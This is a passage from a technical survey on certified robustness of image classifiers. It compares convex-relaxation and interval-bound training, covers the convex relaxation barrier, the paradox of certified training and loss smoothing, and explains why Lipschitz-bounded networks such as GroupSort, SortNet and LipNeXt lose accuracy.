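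### Certified and adversarial training on separated spheres

It is hard to tell from photographs how much of the lost accuracy is due to the data. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) therefore also compared certified and adversarial training on an artificial problem with a known solution. The two classes are spheres with the same centre and different radii. A classifier that separates points by their distance from the centre, with its threshold halfway between the spheres, is perfectly accurate, and no perturbation smaller than half the gap between the spheres can fool it.

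The experiment used COAP for certified training and measured perturbations in l2. COAP uses a tighter convex relaxation than intervals, so the results concern training on convex relaxations in general, of which interval training is the loosest kind. Both training methods used 500 ten-dimensional points and a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. De Bartolomeis and colleagues measured robust accuracy by attack, so failures to prove robustness don't affect the comparison.

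With the perturbation radius fixed at 4, the certified network fell further behind the other network as the spheres got closer together, trailing by up to 30 points in standard accuracy and 35 in robust accuracy. With the spheres fixed at a distance of 20, the gap also grew as the perturbation radius increased. Both networks had the same training points and architecture, so the difference must come from the training method.

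De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute this to unstable neurons, for which COAP's relaxation is much looser than for neurons that stay active or inactive. As the perturbations grow relative to the margin between the classes, it becomes harder to separate the classes without many unstable neurons. The gap also grew with the perturbation radius on CIFAR-10, but they couldn't move its classes closer together, so the evidence on the margin comes only from the spheres.

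Certified training does much worse than adversarial training here, even though the data is well separated. The margin alone doesn't explain the differences between benchmarks, since certified training does far better on MNIST at radius 0.3 than on CIFAR-10, even though that radius leaves less room between the classes. The complexity of the boundary between the classes must matter as well.

The shape of the perturbation set also affected the gap. De Bartolomeis and colleagues allowed perturbations only along k randomly chosen, mutually perpendicular lines. With more lines, one is more likely to point along the shortest path to the decision boundary, which they call alignment. On the spheres, with a radius of 5, the gap grew with k to 25 points in standard accuracy and 45 in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an l2 radius of 2.5 along each line, it reached 15 points in standard accuracy and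 5 in robust accuracy.

Adding lines also enlarges the set of permitted perturbations, so this experiment can't fully separate the effect of alignment from that of size. The measure also can't distinguish between the standard benchmarks, because every l2 or l-infinity ball contains a small step in every direction and is therefore perfectly aligned.

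## Would tighter bounds close the gap?

Tighter bounds could raise certified accuracy if used in verification or in training. A verifier could use them to prove robustness for more images on a finished network, but for networks trained on interval bounds the gain would be small, at most 0.85 points for AD-CERT's student at 8/255. Training with them instead of interval bounds could let the network keep calculations whose intervals are too wide. So far this has added a few points of certified accuracy on small networks at 2/255, but it hasn't beaten interval-based training at 8/255.

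### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1. On a graph with the input across and the output upwards, the ReLU follows the horizontal axis from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises in a straight line to (1, 1). Interval bounds replace this bent line with a rectangle, because they allow any output from 0 to 1 whatever the input is. The triangle relaxation uses the smallest convex set that contains the line, which is the triangle with corners at those three points. Three inequalities describe it:

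output ≥ 0

output ≥ input

output ≤ (input + 1) / 2

The triangle forces the output to be 0 at an input of −1 and 1 at an input of 1. At an input of 0, it allows outputs up to 0.5, though the true output is 0. A ReLU that stays active or inactive over the whole range is linear there and needs no relaxation.

With a triangle for every unstable neuron, finding the lowest possible margin is a linear program. Solving one for every neuron of a large network is slow, so many verifiers keep the triangle's upper edge but replace its two lower edges with a single line. CROWN, which is mathematically the same as DeepPoly, uses either output ≥ 0 or output ≥ input, whichever leaves the smaller area. DeepZ, the relaxation behind COAP, uses a lower line parallel to the upper edge. In the example, the rectangle has an area of 2, the CROWN and DeepZ shapes each have an area of 1, and the triangle has an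 area of 0.5.

### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle still treats each neuron separately. In the earlier example, a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The next layer might compute ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

| Method | Upper bound on the sum |
| --- | --- |
| True maximum | 2 |
| Interval bounds | 4 |
| Triangle relaxation | 3 |
| Triangle relaxation, split into three cases | 2 |
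| Both ReLUs relaxed together | 2 |

Both a and b range over [−2, 2], so each triangle limits its ReLU's output to at most half the input plus 1. The sum is then at most (a + b)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, which can reach 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, for example, each triangle allows an output of 1.5 instead of 1, and the relaxation allows both outputs to be too high at once.

Branch and bound removes the excess by splitting on the sign of a, and then on the sign of b where a is positive. In each of the three resulting cases, the triangle bound is 2. A multi-neuron relaxation reaches the same bound without splitting by adding the inequality ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2, which no set of constraints on the separate neurons can express.

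*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) showed that this weakness is shared by a large family of verifiers that relax the network layer by layer with separate bounds for each neuron, including those that solve the dual problem instead. For ReLU networks, none of them can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation with the best possible bounds on every intermediate neuron, a limit called the convex relaxation barrier.

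Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute those best possible bounds and find out how much it matters. The table shows some of their MNIST results, converted from error rates to accuracies, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The greedy method is a faster approximation, and the exact solver had a time limit of one hour.

| Training | l-infinity radius | Under attack (%) | Certified, greedy (%) | Certified, best triangle bounds (%) | Certified, exact solver (%) |
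| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63 | 24.15 | 34.30 | 51.33 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63 |
| Certified, on a relaxation | 0.1 | 86.61 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 |

On the adversarially trained network, the best triangle bounds certify ten points more than the greedy method but still miss at least 27% of the test images on which the network is provably robust. The true shortfall may be larger, because the exact solver often ran out of time.

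In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius they could certify on ten images per dataset. For the ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks, attacks first succeeded at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the factor was 1.5 to 2.

On the network with certified training, the best triangle bounds miss less than three points, so the barrier mostly affects the verification of networks trained without regard to the verifier. Salman and colleagues make the same point, and note that training on interval bounds had achieved the best certified accuracy at the time, even though interval bounds are much looser than triangle bounds.

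Later verifiers have also got past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but its constraints involve all the neuron's inputs jointly instead of only their weighted sum. Its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. Branch and bound isn't limited by it either.

### The paradox of certified training

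Several groups found that training on tighter bounds gave worse results than training on looser ones, which is surprising if loose bounds penalise robust networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) examined why.

They compared five relaxations: intervals, hBox, CROWN, DeepZ and a version of CROWN-IBP. The hBox relaxation keeps exact linear relations except at unstable ReLUs, and this version of CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the intermediate layers and CROWN for the final bounds. They measured tightness on an ordinary MNIST network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Then they trained small convolutional networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same relaxation, at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

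| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, certified (%) | CIFAR-10, certified (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

Intervals, the loosest relaxation, gave the best networks on both datasets. They did worse than another relaxation in only one of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. On a fully connected FashionMNIST network, CROWN-IBP beat them by 41.1% to 40.4%.

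Jovanović and colleagues prove that, on any network, hBox certifies every image that intervals certify. With the best possible weights for each, hBox therefore certifies at least as many images as intervals do, so its lower certified accuracy after training can't be a limit of the relaxation itself. Training with hBox must have failed to find its best weights, although on test images a difference in generalisation could also contribute. The theorem doesn't cover the other relaxations, because this ordering doesn't hold for them on every network.

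### Jumps and rough loss surfaces

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the training loss. The first is discontinuity. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the network's true minimum output is 1. CROWN computes this correctly when w is 0 or less, because it then bounds the ReLU from below with the line output ≥ 0. When w is above 0, it uses the line output ≥ input instead, and the bound on the network's output becomes w, so at w = 0.01 the bound is 0.01 instead of 1.

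Gradient descent doesn't account for this jump, because the gradient gives only the slope at the current value of w. If we train to raise the bound starting from w = 0.01, gradient descent increases w, moving it away from the much better values just below zero. The hBox and CROWN-IBP bounds have similar jumps, while the interval and DeepZ bounds are continuous.

The second property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the final bound is as a function of the first layer's weights. With intervals, the bound is piecewise linear. With CROWN or DeepZ, it is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the paper's formula allows a degree of up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

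Sungyoon Lee and colleagues had offered a related explanation in 2021, arguing that a relaxation needs a smooth loss landscape as well as tight bounds. By their definition, a landscape is smooth if the loss varies little along the path that training takes. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes a Lipschitz-continuous loss, so it does not apply to hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP. Both groups still attribute the problem to optimisation.

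Comparing relaxations is weak evidence for either account, because each one differs from the others in several ways. A better test by Jovanović and colleagues makes interval bounds artificially worse. In one version they widened every interval by a fixed amount at both ends before each ReLU. In the other, the widening varied in a sawtooth pattern between zero and that same amount, so the bounds were always at least as tight but had jumps. These are the certified accuracies on MNIST, averaged over four runs:

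| Largest widening | No jumps (%) | Few jumps (%) | Very many jumps (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 82.0 | 83.1 | 81.9 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 11.3 |

The tighter bounds gave better networks when there were few jumps, but with very many jumps, training at the largest widening collapsed to 11.3%, which is what a useless network scores. Discontinuity can therefore cancel the benefit of tighter bounds, though how much harm it does depends on the setting. The experiment doesn't show how CROWN's own jumps compare with the ones tested.

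Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but removing one unfavourable property usually made another worse. For example, forcing CROWN to always use the same lower line removed its switching jumps but created new ones elsewhere. None of the modified relaxations outperformed intervals.

### Smoothing the loss

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) change the loss surface instead of the relaxation. They replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over nearby settings drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable, and that its local minima are shallower. In the one-weight example, the cliff at w = 0 becomes a slope that gradient descent can follow. The distribution must be wide enough to smooth the cliff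 but narrow enough to preserve the useful minima.

This average can't be computed exactly for a real network, but two methods approximate it. PGPE measures the loss with a random change added to the weights, measures it again with the same change subtracted from the original weights, and compares the two. Repeating this for many random changes estimates the slope of the average without computing any gradients. RGS averages ordinary gradients at slightly perturbed weights, and two perturbations per step are enough in practice.

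PGPE is extremely slow. Training an MNIST network of about 5,000 parameters took 304 GPU hours with the usual 256 loss evaluations per step. RGS is up to 40 times faster and needs only twice as much compute as training with CROWN, but CROWN itself needs a lot of compute. The largest network that Balauca and colleagues trained with smoothed CROWN bounds has 1.25 million parameters. They call it infeasible to train the CIFAR-10 CNN7, which has 17.2 million, this way.

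The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. "Smoothed" means RGS. All certificates come from MN-BaB, a complete verifier that combines branch and bound with multi-neuron constraints.

| Network | Parameters | Intervals (%) | MTL-IBP (%) | CROWN (%) | CROWN, smoothed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN3 | 6,800 | 37.69 | – | 36.72 | 41.14 |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | 45.36 | 53.81 | 53.16 | 54.91 |
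| CNN5, wider | 1.25 million | – | 56.36 | – | 59.34 |

Smoothed CROWN training performs best on all three networks. On the widest, it reaches 59.34% certified accuracy, three points above MTL-IBP, and standard accuracy also rises, from 70.60% to 72.64%. But the architecture matters more than the bounds, since CTBench reports 64.41% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP with a CNN7, five points higher than smoothed CROWN training achieves here.

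The CNN5 row also shows that the paradox is less general than its name suggests. On that network, CROWN training without smoothing gives certified accuracy eight points higher than interval training, and adding smoothing raises it by less than two more points. Kaulen and colleagues' retuned networks show a similar pattern, with CROWN-IBP five points ahead of plain IBP at 2/255. The original evidence for the paradox came from large radii and from verifiers no tighter than the training bounds.

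At 8/255 smoothing doesn't rescue the tighter bounds:

| Training of a CNN5, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Standard (%) | Certified (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 41.05 | 29.12 |
| MTL-IBP | 44.53 | 29.62 |
| CROWN, smoothed | 40.10 | 25.25 |
| CROWN, smoothed, starting from the interval-trained network | 41.66 | 29.25 |

Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations make so many neurons unstable that the network becomes too hard to verify unless training restricts it strongly, as interval bounds do. This fits the earlier finding that tight intervals help certified accuracy at large radii. If they are right, a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss can't by itself replace the interval penalty at 8/255.

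The case for smoothing as the explanation is weaker than it looks from the headline results. With PGPE on the CNN3, CROWN bounds beat interval bounds at every radius tested. At 8/255, though, PGPE made both networks worse, and CROWN came out ahead only because the interval-trained network lost four points. PGPE also started from an adversarially trained network, while the ordinary runs did not. For RGS, which gave the best results on larger networks, the theory doesn't strictly apply. The average of the gradients on either side of a jump contains no information about the jump, as Balauca and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix.

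Unlike gradient methods, PGPE can train on bounds that have no usable gradient. On an MNIST network of 1,100 parameters, PGPE training with α-CROWN, which optimises the slope of each lower line, gave 85.15% certified accuracy at radius 0.1, compared with 85.00% for PGPE with CROWN and 82.46% for ordinary interval training. The difference between α-CROWN and CROWN is too small to mean much from a single comparison.

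### What interval proofs can do in principle

Good classifiers with tight interval bounds exist, even though interval training produces poor classifiers. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved this in 2020. They showed that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error ε above zero, there is a finite ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box within the region lie within ε of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

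This applies to separated classes. The perfect classifier from the separation theorem has continuous scores, and a perturbation of size t leaves the correct class ahead by at least 2 − 2t/r, where r is half the separation distance. Interval bounds with an error below 1 − t/r are therefore enough to prove the label. For the CIFAR-10 training set at 8/255, the error can be as large as 0.70. So a ReLU network exists for which interval arithmetic alone certifies all 50,000 training images.

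That network would be another lookup table, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small or that training could produce it. But the theorem does show that interval bounds are precise enough to certify a robust classifier on separated images.

A theorem by Matthew Mirman and colleagues (2022) seems to contradict this. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023), the theorem shows that no ReLU network can both compute |x| and have exact interval bounds on every box. The same holds for any function that switches between increasing and decreasing, as |x| does at zero.

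The two theorems are compatible because one allows a small error and the other allows none. The usual network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1 its interval bounds are [0, 2], although |x| never exceeds 1. A better network divides the output into ten slices of height 0.1:

1. For each slice, measure how far x has risen through it, on a scale from 0 to 0.1. Two ReLUs can do this with exact interval bounds.
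2. Do the same for −x, add the two results, and cap the sum at 0.1.
3. Add up the ten slices, which gives exactly |x|.

For the whole range, each slice now has the interval [0, 0.1] and the total is [0, 1], which is correct. Some error remains for short ranges around zero. When x is between −0.05 and 0.05, the lowest slice adds 0.05 from each side, so the upper bound is 0.1, twice the true maximum. The error is at most 0.05 with ten slices and 0.0005 with a thousand, but no finite number of slices removes it. This network also needs 50 ReLUs, whereas two would normally be enough.

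### Exact bounds with triangles

Baader and colleagues studied which functions can be computed by a network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Intervals work for every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable. CROWN-style bounds and triangles also work for every convex one, including |x|. For the same convex function, triangles are exact on exponentially more networks than CROWN-style bounds are. Baader and colleagues see this as a reason to expect better results from tighter training, if the optimisation problems can be solved.

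With two variables, the advantage disappears. A theorem shows that no finite ReLU network can compute max(x, y) and have exact triangle bounds on every box. One example is the obvious network, y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y range from 0 to 1, the triangle's upper bound on the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, while the true maximum is 1.

Written out with their quantifiers, the three results are:

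| Relaxation | For every … | there is … | such that … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals, approximate | continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and every ε > 0 | a finite ReLU network | its bounds are within ε of the true range on every box in the region |
| Intervals, exact | ReLU network that computes \|x\| | a box | its bounds on that box are not exact |
| Triangles, exact | finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) | a box | its bounds on that box are not exact |

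The approximate result also holds for the triangle relaxation, because it is at least as tight as interval bounds. The impossibility theorems set no upper limit on certified accuracy, because a certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the margin, not the exact margin. They do show that a network performing some simple operations must either use extra neurons or have loose bounds, which may make good classifiers harder to find.

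### Relaxing many neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations avoid the failure on max(x, y). In the same network, x is at most 1, so ReLU(x − y) can't exceed 1 − y. Adding this inequality gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on the output. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this example and extends it to the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1. For two inputs, the same approach also gives exact bounds on every smaller box, which the triangle relaxation can't do with any network.

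But their main theorem shows that even a relaxation that treats all neurons of a layer together, as tightly as any convex set can, gives inexact bounds on some networks. Suppose the first layer can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. If the next layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, the relaxation has to allow a value of 0 at the midpoint, while in their example the true minimum is 1.

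Multiplying a network's output by a constant can make the error as large as we like. For every convex input region bounded by flat faces and every number T, there is a ReLU network whose lower bound on that region is too low by at least T. Relaxing several layers together doesn't help in general. Mao and colleagues prove the same result for relaxations that span any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%. Their proof takes a network that has this error and inserts layers that leave their input unchanged between its two halves. A later version of the paper states that all its results have been formalised in Lean, a computer proof language.

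They also prove that for every continuous piecewise linear function and every single input region chosen in advance, some network computes the function there and has exact multi-neuron bounds. The proof clips an existing network's output to the function's true minimum and maximum on that region, which have to be known beforehand. Plain intervals would also be exact there after clipping, so this theorem, unlike the max example, doesn't show an advantage over triangles. For y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, clipping at 1 reduces the interval upper bound from 2 to the correct 1. On the smaller region where both inputs are at most 0.5, the same clip has no effect, and the bound is 1 instead of the correct 0.5.

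For verification, Mao and colleagues show that branch and bound never needs more cases with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and in one example needs exponentially fewer. Their comparison assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until no unstable neuron is left. Practical verifiers stop as soon as the bound proves the label, so the reduction in cases on real networks could be much smaller. Bounding each case also takes far more computation with the tighter relaxation.

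In networks with certified training, missing proofs account for little of the gap, so such relaxations would have to make a difference during training. Mao and colleagues suggest training with them as future work but report no experiments. PGPE could use multi-neuron bounds because it needs no gradients, as Balauca and colleagues point out, but only on very small networks. Even CROWN bounds still require too much computation for training a CNN7.

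## Why do Lipschitz-bounded networks fall short?

Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid the heavy computation that tight bounds require, because a certificate needs only the margin on the unperturbed image. They still lose accuracy, especially as the radius grows. For l2 perturbations, limiting the slope doesn't rule out an accurate and robust classifier, but it is hard to learn wide margins that generalize to new images, and accuracy has improved only slowly with network size.

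### From margin to certified radius

Suppose a perturbation of l2 length t can move a network's list of scores by an l2 distance of at most L × t, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The certificate follows in two steps:

1. A shift of length L × t narrows the margin most when it lowers the highest score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts, L × t/√2 each. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2 × L × t.
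2. The label can't change while the margin is positive, so the prediction is safe for every t below margin/(√2 × L).

With L = 1, certifying an image requires a margin of about 0.20 at radius 36/255 and 1.41 at radius 1.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness if the scores can change quickly. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies the same image at a radius of about 0.24.

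### Keeping the bound tight

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so certificates use an upper bound. The simplest is the product of the layers' constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give a short proof of this bound in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If one layer stretches a distance by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch it by at most 6.

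For ordinary networks this product is usually far too large, because successive layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. After ten such pairs the product is about a million, so the certified radius is about a million times too small.

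Dividing each layer by its Lipschitz constant leaves the certificates as small as before. The product of the constants becomes 1, but each pair of layers now shrinks every distance to a quarter of what it was, so the margins shrink too.

Orthogonal weight matrices give the linear layers a combined Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of its input and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal.

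A penalty during training can push a layer's weights towards orthogonality, but leaves them only approximately orthogonal. Other designs compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every training step. AOL instead rescales each column of the weight matrix, using its overlap with all the columns, so that the layer can't stretch any input. AOL layers needn't be orthogonal at first, but Hu and colleagues note that they are nearly orthogonal after training.

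### Does the constraint limit what a network can classify?

In *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), Béthune, Boissin and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can classify as accurately as any others. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, dividing all its scores by 1,000 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it reached 99.96% accuracy.

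Dividing a network's scores by 1,000 lowers its Lipschitz constant without changing its standard accuracy, but it also divides the margins by 1,000, so the certified radii stay as small as they were. Fitting random labels doesn't require wide margins either.

For any two-class classifier, some 1-Lipschitz function makes the same predictions and certifies each of them at its full robust radius. This function scores each input by its distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by t changes the score by at most t, so the function is 1-Lipschitz. The score's absolute value is exactly the distance an attacker has to cover. The distance-based classifier for separated data relies on the same idea.

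So in principle, the constraint needn't reduce certified accuracy. But a real network has to approximate this distance function, and training has to find that approximation from a limited number of images.

### What the loss rewards

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is poorly suited to 1-Lipschitz networks. It converts scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. With ten classes, a margin of 0.2 over nine tied rivals gives the correct class a probability of only 12%. That margin is enough to certify the image at radius 36/255, but the loss is nearly as high as for a random guess. An ordinary network can raise the probability by scaling up all its scores, but the Lipschitz bound limits how far a 1-Lipschitz network can do this.

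The remedy is to multiply the scores by a constant before computing the loss. A multiplier of 20 raises the 12% to 86%. Béthune and colleagues call this multiplier the temperature, while most other researchers use that name for its inverse.

With a very small multiplier, Béthune and colleagues show, training in effect maximises the average margin, counting wrong predictions as negative. This can produce a poor classifier even when the classes are separate. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line like this:

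| Position | Class | Share of its class | Zigzag score | Straight-line score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | + | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | − | 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | + | 40% | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | − | 50% | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Both scores are 1-Lipschitz. The zigzag classifies every point correctly with an average margin of 0.5. The straight line misclassifies the point at 2, so its accuracy is 80%, but its average margin is 0.6 because the point at 3 is so far on the correct side of the boundary.

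With a large multiplier, by contrast, even tiny margins give a low loss, so training mostly serves to get the labels right. Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default multiplier of 1 for these networks' reputation for low accuracy. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 0.4 million parameters.

Chiron and colleagues measured the trade-off by training Lipschitz-bounded versions of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, with different fixed values of L. This is equivalent to multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by L. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

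| L | Standard (%) | Certified, l2 radius 36/255 (%) | Under attack, l2 radius 0.5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.14 | 55.89 | 47.45 |
| 4 | 78.17 | 62.12 | 51.80 |
| 16 | 85.49 | 47.20 | 46.14 |
| 32 | 86.73 | 30.83 | 41.93 |
| 128 | 88.55 | 0.77 | 32.76 |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improves all three measures, so the default setting gives lower accuracy than necessary. Above 4, standard accuracy keeps rising but certified accuracy falls sharply.

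Much of that collapse occurs because the certificate fails to prove robustness that the network has. At L = 128, the network withstands attacks on 32.76% of test images at radius 0.5, but it certifies fewer than 1% at a radius less than a third as large. This is probably because the loss no longer pushes the network to change its scores as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows. The scores change more slowly around each image, so the decision boundary is much further away than the certificate can show.

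LiST, the method Chiron and colleagues propose, adjusts L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, L settles near 35, with 86.59% standard and 34.52% certified accuracy. A separate experiment with the full training set and the same L gives 25.78% certified accuracy, so certified accuracy is not very stable. Well-matched confidence is useful, but it is a poor guide to certified accuracy.

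Another setting, the offset, subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that class needs a larger lead. With an offset of 3, LiST reaches 63.06% certified accuracy, and its standard accuracy falls to 76.93%. Other losses are designed to avoid making margins larger than necessary. The hinge loss ignores images whose margin exceeds a target, and BRONet, a network by Bo-Han Lai and colleagues, uses a loss that reduces the reward for margins that are already large.

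The loss also determines the radius at which a network performs well. Without generated training images, AOL certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 108/255, while a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters certifies 43.3%. At 36/255, LipNeXt is nine points ahead.

### ReLU and the absolute value

Some 1-Lipschitz architectures can't represent the functions the task requires. In 2018, Todd Huster and colleagues found that standard Lipschitz-bounded ReLU networks can't represent even the absolute value |x|.

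The usual construction of |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows the problem. Its first layer turns x into x and −x, which stretches distances by √2, and adding the two results can stretch them by another √2. Dividing both layers by √2 makes them 1-Lipschitz, but the output is then |x|/2. Its slope is ½ instead of 1, so every margin that depends on it is half as wide as it could be. The decision boundary can still be in the right place, so this limit doesn't contradict Béthune and colleagues.

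ReLU loses slope here because one of its two units always outputs zero. GroupSort, an activation function introduced by Cem Anil and colleagues in 2019, sorts its inputs in small groups and keeps every value. For the same scaled inputs, x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every Lipschitz function with a single output, although Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for l-infinity geometry and doesn't transfer immediately to l2. In 2025, Davide Murari and colleagues proved a similar result for 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for networks with several outputs, which multi-class classifiers use.

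### Weighted sums under l-infinity perturbations

The l-infinity norm causes a more serious problem. An attacker can change every input at once, so a weighted sum is 1-Lipschitz only if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that networks built from such sums and ordinary activation functions can fail on very simple data.

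Suppose an input consists of d zeros and ones, and the label says whether it contains at least one 1. Any two different inputs are 1 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below ½. Now start from all zeros and switch on one input at a time, returning to all zeros after each switch:

1. Add up how much a unit changes over the d separate switches. For each input the total is 1, because it changes in only one of them.
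2. A weighted sum with absolute weights of at most 1 in total can't raise this figure, and neither can a 1-Lipschitz activation function. Each score's total is therefore at most 1, however deep or wide the network is.
3. The difference between two class scores has a total of at most 2, so at least one of the switches changes it by no more than 2/d.
4. That switch has to reverse the label. The margins before and after it add up to at most 2/d, so one of them is at most 1/d.
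5. Under l-infinity perturbations, both scores can move by the full L × t, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 2 × L. With L = 1 it is at most 1/(2d).

For 3,072 inputs the limit is about 0.00016, roughly 190 times smaller than 8/255.

The theorem limits the certificate, but the network may be much more robust than the certificate guarantees. For example, a network could subtract ½ from every input, apply a ReLU, and check whether the average exceeds a tiny threshold. It would withstand almost any perturbation smaller than ½, but its Lipschitz certificate could never exceed 1/(2d).

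Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason such networks do badly even on MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white. But a photograph's label rarely depends on a single pixel, so 1/(2d) is not a limit for CIFAR-10.

Taking the maximum of d inputs avoids the problem, because the maximum is 1-Lipschitz but can still change by 1 when only one input changes by 1. The l-infinity distance nets use this operation, and Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of them can represent every Boolean function. Networks that sort their units in pairs, the practical version of GroupSort, need depth proportional to d for some Boolean functions.

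SortNet generalises both designs. Each unit sorts its values and adds them with weights proportional to 1, ρ, ρ² and so on, where ρ is below 1. If ρ is 0, only the largest value counts and the unit becomes an l-infinity distance unit. Sorting at every unit would be slow and hard to train, so Zhang and colleagues use a random estimate that is correct on average and needs no explicit sorting. Training then takes about as much computation as training an ordinary network.

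SortNet outperforms interval-trained networks at 8/255, which suggests that the choice of layer mattered. But SortNet still mislabels many of its training images, so being able to represent the right functions in theory has not been enough for it to learn them.

### How LipNeXt reached two billion parameters

Constructing orthogonal matrices from free parameters takes a lot of computation, and until recently most Lipschitz-bounded networks had no more than 32 million parameters. In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues removed two of the main sources of computational overhead.

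The first saving is in the training step. LipNeXt updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal, whereas an ordinary gradient step would make it slightly non-orthogonal. The exact rotation is an infinite series, I + A + A²/2 + …, but large networks train in such small steps that three to five terms are usually enough. To stop the errors from building up, the training program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data.

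The second saving comes from dropping convolutions. Hu and colleagues state that a single-channel convolution with wrapped image edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image. For kernels less than half as wide as the image, this is because a kernel that preserves distances must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel had several non-zero entries, some shift would line up exactly one of them with another, and the dot product of the kernel and its shifted copy would be the product of those two entries, which isn't zero.

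LipNeXt therefore shifts a sixteenth of its channels by one pixel in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, the network can't combine neighbouring pixels, so certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels lowers it to 67.4%. For its activation function, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

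With these savings, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million parameters.

### What the extra size achieved

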